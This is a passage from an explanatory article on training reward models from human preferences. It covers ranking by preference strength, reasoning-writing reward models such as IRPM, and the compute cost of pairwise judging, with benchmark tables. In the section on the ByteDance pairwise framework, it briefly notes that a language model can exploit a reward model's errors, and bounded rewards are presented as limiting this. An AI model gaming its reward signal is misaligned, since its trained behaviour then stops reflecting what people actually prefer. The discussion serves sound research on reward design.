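The reward model with the highest accuracy produced the weakest language model. Accuracy may not be the only cause, because each reward model had its own training prompts and GPT-4 judged the Arena-Hard answers. Even so, a lead of one or two points on a reward-model benchmark gives little reason to expect a better language model.

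### Learning from the order of strengths

The scaled loss gives a "much better" label exactly three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. *ResponseRank* (December 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths. It ranks whole comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom.

Take the corrected dose and the polished thank-you note, and suppose raters preferred the first improvement more strongly. If Δ₁ is the corrected dose's lead over the dangerous one and Δ₂ is the polished note's lead over the stiff one, the probability of this ranking is

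e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) · e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1).

The first factor is the probability of choosing the dose comparison as the strongest of the three items, and the second is the probability of choosing the note comparison over the dummy item. Training minimises the negative logarithm of their product. Leads of 2 for the dose and 1 for the note give a loss of 0.72, while leads of 1 and 2 give 1.53. The plain Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases. If the ranking contains one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. With several comparisons, the method can learn which of two improvements on different prompts is larger.

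The method needs a signal of preference strength, but the signal only has to be comparable within a group. For example, fast answers often indicate strong preferences, but some people answer everything quickly, so the method ranks each annotator's response times separately. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61–83% as much data.

The main test on real text used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements of each pair. The researchers repeated the training 30 times and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

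| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

The method matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs when it used agreement as the signal. It doesn't save annotation work over an ordinary dataset, though, because measuring agreement took four judgements of each pair. Response times may have failed as a signal because they included the time annotators spent giving reasons and answering other questions.

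The weak result for stated strength seems to conflict with HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scaled loss helped. The results may differ because HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the strengths given by three annotators with similar views, so its grades partly measure agreement, which isn't the same as importance. The 3-point gain on RewardBench 2 also doesn't show that the sizes of the reward gaps became more accurate, because the benchmark tests whether the model picks the right response.

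### Reward models that write out their reasoning

The reward models above take a response and output a number. A generative reward model first writes an assessment and then either scores one response or picks the better of two.

HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) trained a model to reproduce the annotators' written reasons and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, lower than the 90.0 for a version that only named the better response. Later projects instead let the model write its own reasoning and use reinforcement learning to reward judgements that match the labels.

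*IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) uses this approach to train a model on comparisons, although the model scores one response at a time. For each labelled pair, the model writes four critiques of each response, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. In the main version, a critique of the winner gets +1 if its score is more than δ above the loser's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the loser gets +1 if its score is more than δ below the winner's average.

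Suppose the winner's scores are 8, 8, 7 and 6, averaging 7.25, and the loser's are 5, 6, 6 and 7, averaging 6. If the label is "better", δ is 0, and every critique earns +1 except the one that gave the winner a 6, which earns −1. If the label is "much better", δ is 1, and the critiques that gave a 7 to either response also earn −1. Song and colleagues also tried a reward that increased with the gap, σ of the difference between scores. Training collapsed because the model kept widening the gap after it was ranking the responses correctly.

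Removing pairs with no preference or only a slight one raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7% to 72.9%. Varying δ with the strength of the preference added another 1.1 points. The stated strength of a preference may therefore help partly by showing which labels are reliable.

Song and colleagues also trained three kinds of model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 or so pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference.

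| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no written reasoning | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Generative, scores one response | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Generative, compares two responses | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Both generative models did clearly better than Bradley–Terry on average. Neither was better than the other on both benchmarks. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the 3.5-point difference there could be due to chance. In a separate test with the smaller model, removing the written critique lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%, so the reasoning probably helps.

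Scoring responses separately can also produce ties. The pointwise model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of cases across the benchmarks. Averaging eight scores per response cut the tie rate to 0.47% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but required eight times as many critiques.

Written reasoning doesn't always bring a large gain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for three 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek on three benchmarks. The generative model, which writes critiques, averaged 64.5%, the Bradley–Terry model 64.3%, and a model that read both responses before scoring them 62.9%. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5% without writing critiques. It predicts a distribution of ratings for each response, and training increases the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher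 than one drawn for the other. It started from a different language model, so the method may not be the only reason for its lead.

A model can also compare two responses without writing anything about them. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained at ByteDance on 261,760 human comparisons to answer yes or no to whether one response is better than another. On new pairs similar to the training data, it was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a model that scored each response separately. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. On RewardBench, the two models were about equal.

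### What pairwise judging costs

Seeing both responses is an advantage, but if the judge compares every pair, the number of judgements grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

| Method | Judgements for n responses | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | n | 8 | 64 |
| Compare each with one fixed answer, both orders | 2n | 16 | 128 |
| Compare each with four others | 4n | 32 | 256 |
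| Compare every pair, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al.) estimates that a reward model that writes out its reasoning can use more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as an ordinary reward model, because it may generate hundreds of tokens while the ordinary model does the equivalent work for one.

The ByteDance framework keeps the number of judgements proportional to n by comparing every response with a single reference answer. The reward is the probability that the response beats the reference, averaged over both orders. It can't exceed 1, so once a response clearly beats the reference, the language model gains little by exploiting the reward model's errors. But the reward now depends on the reference. Xu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to choose each reference from a group of sampled answers. The trained language model's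 overall score was 39.2 with a single random answer as the reference, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. They suggest that with the larger group, the ordinary reward model was more likely to pick an answer it had wrongly scored highly.

In the main test, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 on internal tests after pairwise training and 50.9 after standard PPO. Pairwise training also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report no error margins, and the two methods differed in both the reward model and the training objective. An ordinary reward model could also compare each response with the reference by subtracting their scores, so some of the gain may come from having a reference rather than from reading the two responses together.

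Song and colleagues measured the time taken by three methods on the same hardware, including RM-R1, a generative model that compares pairs.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours |
| IRPM, scores one response | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours |
| RM-R1, compares two responses | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours |

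IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1 but saved more time when it was used to train the language model. A developer who trains several language models with one reward model would save that time on each. Bradley–Terry was still the fastest by far.

In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues used different reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter language model that started with 47.9% accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Training with IRPM raised this to 54.0%, and averaging four IRPM scores per response raised it to 56.6%, higher than RM-R1 achieved with the same amount of compute. IRPM also did better than an existing Bradley–Terry model, but that model had a different base model and training data. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so these gains may not carry over to requests where quality is a matter of taste.
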